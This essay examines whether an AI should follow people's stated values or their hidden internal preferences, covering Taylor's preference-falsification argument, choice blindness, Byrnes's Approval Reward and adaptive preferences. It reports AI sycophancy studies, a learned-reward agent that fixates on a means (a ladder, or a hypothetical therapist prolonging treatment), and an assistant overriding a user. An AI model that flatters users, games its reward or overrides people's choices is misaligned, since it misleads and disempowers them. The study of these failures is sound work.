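The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that people's answers to many political questions reflected real opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business changed so haphazardly that he concluded most people had no real opinion on the question. Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same pattern in people whose opinions were stable.

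The best-known evidence that people don't know themselves concerns the reasons they give for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

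People also blamed influences that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. More than half said the noise had lowered their rating of the film, although their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they often rely on general theories about its plausible causes, much as an onlooker would.

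Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the experimenters could see an influence only by comparing groups of people, which a single participant could not do. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, offered another explanation for the stocking choices: shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, preferring each pair that seemed at least as good as the best so far. If so, they really were judging quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which they looked.

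Nisbett and Wilson challenged people's reports of their reasons, but this leaves room for people to know their own values. They accepted that a person knows more than an observer does about her own emotions, evaluations and plans. A shopper who is wrong about why she likes a pair of stockings can still be right that she likes them.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness experiments seem to go further, because people in them often fail to notice that someone has switched their answer. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch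 immediately in 13 per cent of these trials, or 26 per cent counting cases where they later said they had suspected something. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand, such as earrings that the woman they had picked wasn't wearing.

Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, so the group moved on to morals and politics. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements. When participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper replaced two statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was permissible. When the experimenter asked participants to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued fluently for the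 opposite of what they had first said. People who had given more extreme ratings corrected the change more often.

Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers on political issues so that their overall score favoured the other side. The 162 participants noticed at most 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent accepted the altered overall score (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Afterwards, 48 per cent were open to voting for either side, though some of these had been undecided from the start. In later experiments, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found that shifts in opinion were still there a week later (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018).

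When other researchers ran a large version of the experiment in Argentina, many participants accepted altered answers, but the effect on voting intentions did not appear (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017, *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*). Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. They seem to have kept some trace of their original views.

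Careful questioning also helps. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but had an interviewer first help participants recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches.

These experiments are good evidence that a person can explain herself fluently without describing what moved her. They are weaker evidence that people don't know their values. Someone handed the wrong photograph may have slightly preferred one face and forgotten which. Someone who reads her own rating next to a reversed moral statement may assume that she misread the question, or trust the form more than her memory. Both could still give their original answers if the experimenter asked again.

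The shifts in opinion that lasted a week are harder to explain by forgetfulness or politeness. Some participants probably had no firm view on the issue and formed one while defending the altered answer, so even a better survey could not have found a hidden value in them. This probably applies less to strong convictions, since people with strong opinions were much better at catching the changes. No one has shown that sleight of hand can make someone forget an aim she has held for years, such as becoming a doctor.

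The Mina who has misjudged medicine is ignorant of herself in a different way, because she is wrong about how a life she has never tried would feel. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) found that junior academics expected to be unhappy for years if they were refused a permanent post. Academics who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had succeeded. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that such studies exaggerate the error, because people predicting their reaction think about the event, while people reporting later describe their general mood. Even so, Mina's sincere prediction about ward work is still a guess.

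### Which reports to rely on

According to Blair and colleagues, a person is likely to misreport her views only if she has someone in mind who might learn her answer, believes they could find it out or guess it, thinks they would prefer a particular answer, and expects to suffer if she doesn't give it. Removing any one of these conditions should be enough to make misreporting unlikely. The Saudi men could answer truthfully because their neighbours would never see what they wrote. If Mina's parents pay for her AI assistant and can read its calendar, all four conditions hold, and her answers to it are little more trustworthy than what she says at dinner.

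Where these conditions are absent, people's anonymous answers about ordinary social and political questions are usually good enough to show what most of them think. The answers can't settle a close question, because the likely errors are too large. The Chilean results show that errors can exceed 10 points even online. Answers about loyalty to a repressive government, or about one's own crimes, are much less trustworthy. Repeating a promise of secrecy may not help. Bursztyn and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that it can make people more aware that the question is sensitive.

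Privacy doesn't help when people don't know their own values, so in those cases the subject of the question matters more. A person's word is good evidence of a strong attitude towards something familiar, especially if she gives the same answer on different days. It is weaker evidence of how much she would sacrifice for that thing, and weaker still of why she holds the attitude. Mina paints every night, so she can reliably tell an assistant that she enjoys it, but she can't yet report whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

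## Why might internal preferences count as a person's real values?

Mina could be lying or mistaken when she says she wants to be a doctor. Because people's words can mislead in these ways, Jessica Taylor thinks an AI system should go by what the optimisers in a person's brain aim at. Her argument is spread across a 2021 essay on selfishness and preference falsification, her 2023 essay on why alignment is difficult, and her replies to readers.

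### Taylor's premises

Put together, her case runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain contains one or more processes that approximate expected utility maximisers. (Taylor states this as an assumption.)
2. What these maximisers aim at depends significantly on human evolution. (She states this as an assumption too.)
3. People often say they want things that their maximisers don't aim at, largely because of social pressure. (She argues for this.)
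4. Social pressure distorts the maximisers' aims less than it distorts speech. (She argues for this.)
5. What a person wants, in the sense that matters for alignment, is what her maximisers aim at. (This is her definition of values, and she gives some reasons for it.)

She concludes that an AI system should serve the maximisers' aims when they differ from what the person says.

Taylor admits that the first assumption may be "in some ways problematic" and expects psychology and neuroscience to fill in the details. We can suppose for now that such maximisers exist. The assumption about evolution matters mostly to her separate argument that an AI without our evolutionary history would not come to share our goals by default. Here it somewhat supports premise 4, since parents and neighbours should find it harder to change an aim that people are born with. Taylor accepts that upbringing may affect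 the maximisers, but less than it affects speech.

She argues that falsification is common, citing, for example, people who claim not to mind which restaurant they go to and stated values that change over the centuries faster than genes do. Even if it is less common than she thinks, her conclusion could still hold where it does occur.

### Evidence and authority

A claim about evidence is easy to confuse here with a claim about authority. The first is that to find out what Mina wants, we should look at what motivates her rather than at what she says. The second is that others should help her pursue whatever motivates her, even if she objects.

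Suppose a smoker is trying to quit and has asked a friend not to give her cigarettes. When she gets anxious, she searches her coat pockets for one. Her friend can see that she wants a cigarette, but that doesn't mean he should buy her a packet.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman draws a related distinction in welfare economics, which often judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (Hausman, 2012) argues that satisfying a preference does not by itself make anyone better off, but that preferences can be evidence of what would. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman, 2012) argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are poor evidence. Hausman's subject is well-being, but preferences may have authority for other reasons, since people may have a right to run their own lives even when they choose badly. Still, his work shows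 that knowing exactly what a person prefers does not settle why anyone should act on it.

### Wants are harder to fake than words

Taylor points out that speaking is an action, and that people tend to repeat actions that are rewarded. If academics would lose their jobs for defining "good" in a heretical way, few will publish heretical papers on ethics, whatever they privately think. Mina keeps dinner peaceful by talking about medicine. She can avoid mentioning her painting when her father is in the room, but she can't stop wanting to paint just because he is there.

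Taylor also thinks people under threat sometimes hide the threat from themselves. Kuran's secret ballot would not help such a person, because she would sincerely write down the safe answer. If she still has her earlier wants but is unaware of them, they may be the only accurate record of what she would choose without the threat.

Other people can't observe a person's internal preferences directly, so it doesn't help them that these preferences are harder to fake than statements. They have to infer what Mina wants from her behaviour, and people can fake behaviour too. Kuran's rioter, for example, joins in because staying at home looks dangerous. Taylor accepts that values are states of mind. If they are, an AI's trainers have no list of correct answers to check its guesses against. Taylor suggests inferring people's goals from their plans, though this has its own difficulties.

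Still, some behaviour is much better evidence than speech. Mina paints alone and shows the results to no one, so she probably isn't painting for an audience. Choices can also be more informative when nobody has a reason to lie. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found in an experiment that people conveyed their preferences to AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting their preferences into words.

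None of this gives the wants any authority, as one of Taylor's own examples shows. At the end of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith, who has been tortured, declares his love for the dictator, Big Brother. Taylor calls this the ultimate act of preference falsification. But in the last sentence, the narrator states as fact that Winston loves Big Brother. On that reading, the torturers have changed what Winston wants as well as what he says. His new want is genuine and he couldn't easily fake it, but an AI system that served it would be finishing the torturers' work.

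### Means and ends

A person has a *terminal goal* if she wants something for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* if she wants it for what it leads to. Mina may want to be a doctor only because she thinks the job is secure. If someone offered her an equally secure job as an illustrator, she would lose interest in medicine, but an assistant that had recorded "medicine" as her goal would keep pushing her towards it. This is another reason to look for the preferences behind stated values, even when people state them honestly. Taylor's definition of values doesn't mention the distinction, but she seems to have terminal goals in mind, since she rejects one proposed example of a human value because it is instrumental.

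It can be hard to tell whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has given boredom as an example of a basic human value. Taylor thinks it is instrumental, because bored people find useful things to do. One of her readers replied that fear of heights is useful too, since it stops people falling off cliffs, but people are born with it and would have it even where it was no use. Evolution may have favoured a fear because it kept our ancestors alive, even though nobody felt it *in order to* stay alive. A better test than usefulness is whether a person would still want something if it led to nothing else.

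An AI system that learns from choices can easily miss this distinction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

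They use a three-state model to show how badly things can go wrong. In the *waiting* state, nothing happens and the reward is 0. The *means* gives a reward of −1. The *end* gives a large reward, say 100, after which the person goes back to waiting. The AI can go round this loop or stay at the means. Suppose each loop takes 100 steps on average, with 98 spent waiting, one at the means and one at the end. The loop then gives an average reward of (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step.

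The *value* of a state differs from its reward because it also counts what is likely to follow. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end comes next. Marklund and colleagues are interested in an AI whose learned reward function $\hat r$ mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

(They also allow for shifts and changes of scale, which don't affect what the AI does.) Suppose the mixture is only 5 per cent value, so $\beta = 0.05$.

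| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99 | about 100 |

Going round the loop earns about 1.04 per step under the learned rewards, while staying at the means earns 3.9, so the AI goes to the means and never leaves. Under the true rewards it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result and worse than doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this model any fixed degree of mixing has this effect once the end is rewarding enough and takes long enough to reach again.

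AI systems can mix up means and ends because of how they learn. People consider what will happen next when they choose, but a common training method assumes that they compare only the rewards in the stretch of behaviour they are shown. Given unlimited data on choices between single steps, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward, and so treats every means entirely as an end. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of the two. In an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

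Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to put off washing her hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI trained on choices between transcripts of professional therapists' sessions might learn to treat the one-minute delay as an achievement in itself. Because a cured patient stops coming, the AI would collect more reward by asking for one-minute delays indefinitely. The company behind it would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then start to value some other means for its own sake. The proofs that mixing means with ends leads to the worst possible result cover only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards fit their definition of mixing exactly.

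The result is a good reason for an AI to look for what people want for its own sake. It is a weaker reason to rely on behaviour rather than words to find this out. Alice wasn't pretending or making a mistake when she chose the vegetables, but her choice still didn't show why she wanted them. If she said "I only eat them for my health", she would tell the assistant something it couldn't learn from a hundred identical choices. People are often wrong about their reasons, as the shoppers with the stockings were, but Alice's explanation would at least give the assistant something to check.

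Ends usually have authority over means, because a person would drop a means that stopped working. If Mina wants medicine for the security, this justifies looking past her stated goal to the security. But if she believes in medicine and paints when she is tired, the argument doesn't apply, because painting is not what she wants medicine for, and the two are separate ends that compete for her evenings.

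### Would free people accept an AI that seeks their approval?

Millidge suggested that an AI could learn human values from a large collection of people's judgements, by predicting what they would say. Taylor replied that this would capture only what people say about their values. She added that people who act for themselves would have reasons not to let the future be "controlled by an AI optimizing for human approval".

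Such an AI could win approval by doing things that people have good reason to like, or by changing people so that they approve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, a system that respects people's agency can score no better than one that shapes what they want.

Experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily, suggest that the danger is real. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and the others got one that disagreed more readily. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and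 were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, gave similar results.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Naveed and Fain then tested several versions of one model with about 400 people, who either discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version was right 82 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the ordinary model. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying,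 and trusted it less. They may have been reacting to its tone, since a conversation about the four-day week gives people little chance to notice accuracy. Versions that flattered people more than the ordinary model did got no better ratings.

So Taylor is right that approval is a poor target. But the stated value in these studies is truthfulness, while people respond to flattery. They could well like flattery because of an innate drive for other people's approval, the sort of thing Taylor's maximisers might aim at. An AI that served such a maximiser would flatter people more skilfully. Taylor could answer that the participants wanted good advice and mistook flattery for it, so the maximisers were misinformed. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

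Unlike the point about faking, this argument concerns authority, because it depends on what people would allow an AI to do. But the same test causes trouble for Taylor's own proposal, since the Mina who believes in medicine would not let an assistant overrule her in favour of something it had detected in her brain. One could exclude her refusal by counting people as free only when their maximisers prevail, but then the argument would be circular. Taylor comes close to conceding this in the 2023 essay, where she calls it basically a tautology that relatively unconstrained people would prefer an AI aligned with human values, because she uses "human values" to mean whatever such people would care about.

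### When everyone wants what everyone wants

Taylor also worries about values people hold as a group. Suppose everyone is under pressure to be unselfish, so each person says she wants "the common good". If the common good is roughly the average of what people say they want, the phrase refers mostly to itself and may have little to do with what anyone originally wanted.

Three friends are deciding how much to spend on dinner. Individually, they would choose £10, £20 and £60 a head, which averages £30. If each of them says "whatever the group wants", any figure fits their answers. They could all say £30 or all say £500, and each would be correctly reporting the group's wishes.

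Now suppose each friend gives some weight to her own wish. Let $p_i$ be the amount that friend $i$ would choose by herself, $r_i$ the amount she says, $\bar p$ and $\bar r$ the averages of these, and $a$ the weight she puts on the group. Then

$$r_i = (1-a)\,p_i + a\,\bar r$$

and averaging over the friends gives $(1-a)\,\bar r = (1-a)\,\bar p$. For any $a$ below 1, the average answer equals the average private wish. Even if the friends care 99 per cent about the group, "what the group wants" means £30. It loses its content only when $a$ is exactly 1.

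Economists have met the same problem in studying people who care about one another's happiness. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives examples in which the levels of happiness have no solution or more than one. If two people are each exactly one unit happier than the other, no pair of numbers fits. If each person's happiness is the square root of the other's, they could both be at 0 or both at 1. But benevolent people can still have definite preferences over who gets what, and *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when they do. In simple cases, it is enough that the weights each person puts on the others add up to less than one.

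Taylor's conformists lack what Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, call *core preferences*, the ones a person follows when the other person doesn't mind either way. A generous mother can have strong core preferences but often set them aside for her son. A pure conformist always adopts the other person's preferences, so her core preference is complete indifference between all options.

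Taylor's conclusion therefore holds strictly only for a society of pure conformists, though a society close to that could still be misled for a long time. Suppose the three friends falsely believe at first that the group wants to spend £100 a head. In each round of discussion, everyone gives 90 per cent weight to the previous round's average answer and 10 per cent to her own wish. After ten rounds, the average is still about £54. If they gave their own wishes half the weight, it would be almost exactly £30.

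This is a good reason not to learn people's values by asking them what is best for everyone. We can instead ask a better question in private, such as "What would you choose if the others didn't mind?", without examining the brain's maximisers. The answer still wouldn't capture everything a person wants, because someone who would choose the £60 dinner may sincerely care more that her friend can afford to come.

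### Can people who hide their wants build an AI that serves them?

In the 2021 essay, Taylor asks whether people who deeply falsify their preferences could build an AI aligned with human values, and answers "probably not". She imagines an institution where everyone works towards a goal that a committee has written. Unless the committee has somehow captured what humans want, the staff are working towards something else. She argues that making the goal "build a friendly AI" doesn't help, because the phrase means nothing until it connects with something somebody actually wants.

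She draws partly on her own years in alignment research. She came to think she had been trying to avoid being bad, or seeming bad, and had only been pretending to work on the problem.

One objection is that people make good things for others without wanting those things themselves. Someone with perfect hearing can design a hearing aid because its users will complain if it whistles. Such feedback works less well for an AI that people rate highly when it flatters them, or for one whose mistakes take decades to show. In those cases, somebody has to judge, before any complaints arrive, whether the system is doing what people want. A researcher who has learned to ask only what her boss would approve of may judge this badly. Taylor's argument is most plausible for the people who decide how a project defines human values, which is the part of the work she singles out.

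It is unclear how much falsification would disqualify someone. One reader asked whether a person who hides some of her wants could still work from the others. Another asked whether people who say politically correct things must also be lying about liking chocolate. Taylor answered that falsifying one value tends to lead to falsifying others, especially related ones, but not all of them. She also allows that a project could include people who falsify their preferences, provided everyone can tell who they are. Apart from her own experience, she offers little evidence about how such people work.

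Even if she is right, her argument is about who should build the system. A researcher who is entirely honest about what she wants could still build an AI that follows people's stated values, or the values they endorse on reflection.

### Whose purposes does the AI serve?

Taylor's best reason for giving hidden wants authority is her remark in the same essay that a person who falsifies her preferences ends up serving someone else's values instead of her own. If the version of Mina who is lying to her parents asks for a study timetable, an assistant that simply draws one up is serving her parents' values. Taylor thinks that people in this position have stopped treating their own interests as important. An AI that took them at their word would ignore those interests too.

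This is a strong argument in that kind of case, but the hidden want has authority because Mina herself would claim it if she were safe. Kuran's concept of a private preference is enough to explain this, without a theory of maximisers. For the Mina who believes in medicine, the same argument counts against following the internal preference. An assistant that steered her towards art school because of something in her brain would replace her purpose with one she rejects, much as the parents do in the other story.

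Some philosophers think that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, which would give at least some preferences authority directly. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes this view of *informed* preferences. But a maximiser in the brain may be badly informed, and Taylor's definition doesn't require it to be well informed. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object to equating welfare with satisfied preferences because people can prefer what is worse for them when their beliefs are false, and sometimes aim at things other than their own good.

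Hausman and McPherson instead treat preferences as evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this doesn't yet fully solve the problem, because someone still has to show that preferences are good evidence. Someone would have to show the same for internal preferences. A taste for sugar was probably a good guide to what to eat when food was scarce, but it is a poor one in a supermarket.

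Some wants should carry little weight even if they are genuine. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it "far from obvious" that AI should be aligned with human preferences, and note that some humans are sadists. A sadist may hide his wish to hurt people behind kind words, and his internal preferences would then show what he wants more accurately than his words do. Taylor can say that an AI should not serve that wish, because she treats alignment as only one standard for judging an AI's goals and wants people to pursue their own values in ways that don't conflict too much with other people's. But then this limit on conflict, rather than the sadist's internal preferences, determines what the AI should do for him.

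## Are internal preferences free of culture, and would that give them authority?

Taylor's case for serving hidden wants assumes that social pressure distorts what people say much more than what they want. If upbringing shapes the wants too, looking past a person's words may only uncover more of what other people taught her.

### Taylor's signs of falsification

In her 2021 essay, Taylor lists seven signs that people commonly misstate what they want. One is that stated values change between historical periods far more than human genes do, and are often simple, such as productivity or a religious rule. If genes largely determine what people want, many people in each period must have professed values they didn't have.

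This argument works only if genes determine what people want in some detail. Languages also change faster than genes, and people don't merely pretend to speak them. One of Taylor's readers suggested that many people in past societies sincerely held the values she finds terrible. Kuran's theory allows for this, since children can come to believe what their parents only pretended to believe.

Taylor also notes that children express much the same values everywhere, while adults express those of their culture. She takes this to mean that adults have learned to hide what they want, but they may instead have learned to want new things. An adult who grew up eating very spicy food will cook it for herself even when she eats alone. Some adult wants, such as sexual ones, also develop with age, and their absence in young children doesn't make them false.

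A third sign is conflict with evolutionary psychology, as when people say that sexual repression is good. Taylor approvingly quotes a stronger claim by the writer Michelle Reilly. If people claim to value something other than what they think would have maximised their reproductive success in the ancestral environment, Reilly would presume that they are lying, mistaken or showing the effects of falsification that their culture imposed.

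Evolution gave people hunger, lust and affection, which tended to produce descendants in the past, rather than the single goal of having descendants. A couple who use contraception and say they don't want children may be reporting their wants accurately. Someone who praises chastity may feel strong desire and also sincerely want not to act on it, and evolutionary psychology can't show which of these conflicting wants she would call her own.

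The other signs are also ambiguous. People who say they don't mind which restaurant they go to may care more about the company than the food. People who say they want to do something but never find the motivation may be weak-willed, like the Mina who believes in medicine. Depression can take away someone's motivation to do things she values, so losing motivation this way doesn't show that her values were false. Schools that train pupils to please teachers put pressure on them, but this doesn't show how many pupils only pretend to agree.

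A better test is what people say when the pressure is removed. The list experiments are designed to do this, but their results vary too much by topic to support a general presumption that people's stated values are false.

### Jains and Mongols

A commenter on Taylor's 2023 essay argued that an AI could learn human values from examples, much as children seem to. He doubted that the values could be mostly built in, since the same species produced both the Jains and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. Jainism is an Indian religion that forbids harming living things, and some of its monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects. Genghis Khan's armies massacred the inhabitants of whole cities.

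Taylor replied that children learn what they are supposed to say about values, but also have a partly built-in sense of what to aim for. Another commenter objected that socialisation deeply affects the aims themselves, and that we shouldn't think of it as training people to fake values. Taylor thinks socialisation affects aims less than speech because aims are harder to fake.

But something can be hard to fake and still be learned. Few adults can fake a Glasgow accent, yet almost any child who grows up in Glasgow learns one. If preferences are like accents, they are good evidence of what a person is really like, even though they are largely a product of where she grew up.

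Taylor has better support from evidence that biology makes some things easier to learn than others. She says she has heard that children readily learn to fear snakes from frightened adults, but don't learn to fear flowers this way. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) found something similar in monkeys. They edited videos to make a monkey appear frightened of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys who watched the snake videos became afraid of snakes, but those who watched the flower videos did not become afraid of flowers. Even so, the monkeys had to see another monkey's fear of snakes before they became afraid themselves.

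Taylor could also say that Jains and Mongols share deeper aims and differ only in how they pursue them. A monk and a soldier may both want the respect of their own people, which the monk earns by sweeping insects from his path and the soldier by fighting. The wants would then be universal, but too general to guide an AI. If it knew only that a man wanted respect, it couldn't tell whether to help him sweep or fight.

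### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steve Byrnes thinks the desire for respect has an innate source, which he calls *Approval Reward*. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical companion, Zoe. When he and Zoe are paying attention to each other, his brain rewards him if she seems pleased and penalizes him if she seems displeased. He therefore comes to want Zoe to like him and what he does. The effect also occurs, more weakly, when he only imagines what she would think.

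*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a spider to explain the last step, in which a thought rather than an event triggers a reward. Evolution could equip the brain to detect a big spider in view, but not one hidden behind the sofa. If the sight of a spider were the only unpleasant part, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain extends the penalty to situations that seem similar, so believing a spider is nearby stays unpleasant even when it is out of sight. In the same way, the pleasure of a friend's approval extends to the thought of it.

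Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day, mostly without people noticing. In one of his examples, which is very close to Mina's case, an 18-year-old plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so she can't be repeating something that was rewarding before. Something must make the class attractive to her now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always the approval she gets, or imagines getting, for being on her way to becoming a doctor.

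Suppose this is true of the Mina who likes the idea of being someone patients thank. Her want is real and can motivate her to go to a chemistry class. It is also exactly what an AI following Taylor's proposal would look for in her brain. Yet she has it largely because the people around her admire doctors. In a family that admired painters, the same innate drive could have made her want to paint.

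According to Byrnes, approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will probably see walking as what he truly wants and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are mostly those that would impress the people they like and admire.

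This is also a problem for Kuran's idea of a private preference. A secret ballot stops a voter's neighbours from seeing her choice, but she can still imagine what they would think of it. One of Byrnes's readers reported deliberately replacing the imagined people whose approval they cared about with a fictional character, and then starting to feel proud of acting selfishly, which had almost never happened before. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that changing the imagined audience can change what someone wants.

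### Is the drive innate?

Byrnes thinks people are born with this drive because it appears early and reliably in life, and because people can't easily stop caring about admiration even when they know that nothing else depends on it. He also points to sociopaths. The psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals for pity as a warning sign of sociopathy. Byrnes thinks this is because seeking pity conflicts with most people's desire to be admired, while sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward, so for them it is just a useful tactic.

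Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also argues that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain. This makes an innate approval signal more plausible but doesn't show that one exists. The brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce it are still hypothetical.

People might instead learn to want approval. One reader suggested that doing what the community would approve of is a sensible rule in an unpredictable world. Byrnes replied that people drop such rules when they no longer help. For example, he usually wears boots in snow but goes without them when he sees no need. The wish to be liked doesn't seem to go away so easily.

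The early appearance of the drive is weaker evidence, because babies depend on adults for food and comfort and could quickly learn that pleasing them brings rewards. Byrnes can answer this too, since he thinks a learned desire fades once it stops predicting rewards. If the drive were learned this way, adults who can feed themselves should gradually stop caring what others think. But this answer depends on his theory of learning being right.

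Other readers thought Approval Reward explained too much. Byrnes had said that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying the pride of saving, and one reader asked how this could be tested against other explanations. Another replied that the saver might instead enjoy making progress towards a goal. This second reader's ageing parents had started exercising partly for the reader's approval, but also because they had decided it was worth doing.

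Byrnes agreed that the drive for approval is only one of dozens of innate drives. He said a hungry person may go out to buy food even if she is embarrassed about it. This is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Byrnes can attribute what people do to the drive for approval when they are proud of it and to some other drive when they are embarrassed. A fair test would require predicting in advance which desires would fade in someone who stopped caring about approval.

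Even if Byrnes is wrong that the drive is innate, Taylor's proposal still faces a problem as long as most people find approval rewarding and this affects what they come to want. If they learned to find it rewarding, upbringing has shaped their wants even more deeply than Byrnes thinks.

### Sour grapes

People's wants can also change to fit what they can have. In the fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster treats the fox as having really stopped wanting them, and calls this an *adaptive preference*. If the fox still wanted the grapes and only said they were sour to save face, he would be falsifying his preference.

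The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them. Elster argues that we therefore can't use his preference to justify keeping them from him, even though doing so doesn't seem to harm him.

Elster proposed a condition that rules out such cases. Write $x\,P_1\,y$ if a person prefers $x$ to $y$ when one set of options is open to her, and $x\,P_2\,y$ if she prefers $x$ to $y$ when a different set is open. Her preferences are autonomous in his sense only if there are no $x$ and $y$ for which

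$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x$$

In other words, changing what she can have shouldn't reverse her ranking.

Suppose Mina prefers art to medicine until her parents lose their savings and can no longer pay for art school, while a scholarship would still cover medicine. A year later she thinks art school is for dreamers, has given away her easel and studies biology every evening. She now favours medicine in what she tells her family, what she would write on a secret ballot, what she does and what motivates her. An AI looking for a gap between what she says and what she wants wouldn't find one. Only someone who knew what she wanted before her parents lost their savings could see that her ranking had reversed.

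Even a reversal like this can be harmless. Mina might have decided to make the best of things and taught herself to love medicine. Elster calls this *character planning* and distinguishes it from what happens to the fox, who changes without meaning to. He suggests that people who plan their characters tend to think better of what they can have, while adaptive preferences tend to make people think worse of what they can't have.

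The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes much more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In one poor desert area of southern India, women were severely malnourished and had no reliable source of clean water. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished and didn't seem angry about their situation. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their lives, they began to demand clean water and electricity from local officials.

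Nussbaum concludes that we can't work out what people are owed from their existing preferences. She instead proposes a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy. She objects to only some of the preferences that adapt to circumstances, since a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has lost nothing important.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader agrees that we need some idea of a good life to recognise harmful adaptation. But she argues that people who have adapted to deprivation can still choose for themselves. Suppose a woman always eats last and takes the smallest portion. She may think she deserves less, or she may be keeping the peace in a household she can't afford to leave. Khader wants development workers to discuss such choices with the people who make them, rather than assume their judgement is damaged.

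Her warning also applies to AI systems. An assistant that took the woman's habit as proof that she doesn't value herself might start overriding her. It would do better to ask why she eats last and help her find a way to afford more food or to move out.

Khader defines harmful adaptive preferences as those that are bad for a person, formed in bad conditions, and likely to change if she thought them over and her conditions improved. A preference's origin is only part of this test. Everyone forms preferences under some influence, and many of those preferences are harmless.

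### Does an evolved origin count for more?

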